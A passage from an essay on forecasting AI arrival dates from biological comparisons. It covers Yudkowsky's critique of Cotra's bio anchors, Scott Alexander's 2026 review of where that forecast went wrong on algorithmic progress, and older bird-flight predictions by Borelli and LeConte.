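Yudkowsky (2021) attacks that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. They also use computation in different ways, and he thinks comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about those differences.

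On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph, and biology gives only one data point, for a process that worked very differently from engineering. He thought that estimates based on evolution would predictably be too high, since researchers would look for methods that needed less computing power and find some.

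The report did account for better algorithms, assuming they would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky reckoned that, at that rate, a programmer using 2006 methods could have matched professional Go players with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

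The comparison with watts is clever but goes a little too far. More computation has fairly reliably made neural networks better, so there was some reason to count operations rather than watts. It was still a guess that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain uses.

Yudkowsky's predictions have fared no better. He admits in the dialogue that in 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control. He also doubts that mixture-of-experts networks, which he cites as a possible improvement, will prove useful, but some large models now use them.

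### The parameter that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) revisited Cotra's forecast after it had begun to look about 20 years too late. He relied on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. The important quantity is *effective compute*, which multiplies growth in computing power by growth in how efficiently algorithms use it.

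| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column.) Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computing, which required foreseeing the enormous construction of data centres. They greatly underestimated algorithmic progress and made a smaller error by ignoring the growing length of training runs.

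Alexander estimates that effective compute must grow by a factor of about 10^12. At a constant rate, that would take 22 years if it grew 3.6 times a year and 12 years if it grew 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would reduce the 22 years to 13.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, programs could match a 2012 image-recognition network with 44 times less training computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a system that nobody has built. Matching the 2012 network was an easy task, and according to Alexander, later research found that apparent progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the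 obvious improvements.

The forecast's largest error came from a number that was not drawn from biology, but that doesn't show the biological numbers were right. Alexander reports that if Cotra had kept only one anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, her dates would hardly have changed, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Since the forecast barely depends on the evolution estimate, it can't show whether that estimate was any good. Alexander admits that the method may have worked as intended or may have been lucky.

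Alexander also judges Cotra's forecast largely by other forecasts. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030, which he says fits the current mood. But transformative AI in Cotra's sense would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and nothing like that has happened. Her median date of around 2050 looks late, but it has not yet been proved wrong.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought, either because existing methods would work quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and the first seems to be happening. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the algorithm forecast.

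### Where the comparisons held

A much older prediction based on birds has held. In *De motu animalium* (1680), the physiologist Giovanni Borelli compared birds' flight muscles with human muscles and concluded that nobody could fly by flapping artificial wings. People have since flown under their own power, but with pedals, a propeller and very light materials, and nobody flies the way Borelli's contemporaries hoped to. Borelli and LeConte both reasoned from the muscles of birds, but Borelli's prediction held because a person with strapped-on wings still depends on muscle, whereas LeConte applied the limit to machines that don't.

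Biology has also been a good guide to what is possible. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, and brains prove that matter can think on 20 watts. Forecasters did worse when they treated an animal's limit as a machine's limit, as LeConte did, or assumed a machine would need as much computing power as the brain, as Moravec did. Cotra used engineering trends to forecast spending more accurately, and Moravec used them to predict correctly that supercomputers would reach the speed he wanted by 2010.

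This pattern rests on fewer than a dozen cases, and they aren't independent. Kruel, Kelly and Hoel make related arguments, and Kurzweil and Cotra built on Moravec's method. Writers also tend to remember failures. LeConte, for example, is famous among people who write about AI because the Wright brothers proved him wrong so soon. Suppose people had made 100 predictions from biology and half were right, but later writers mentioned one in five of the wrong predictions and one in fifty of the right ones. Readers would hear of ten failures and one success.

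Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the difference that mattered. We now know that engines improved faster than LeConte expected, but his readers in 1888 had to guess. The dates that Kurzweil and Legg gave in about 2000 have not passed, so we can't yet confirm Yudkowsky's claim that biological forecasting is a trick that never works. If human-level AI arrives before 2030, their simple counts of the brain's operations will have predicted it better than Cotra's far more careful model, but it will be hard to say whether Kurzweil and Legg were right for the right reasons.
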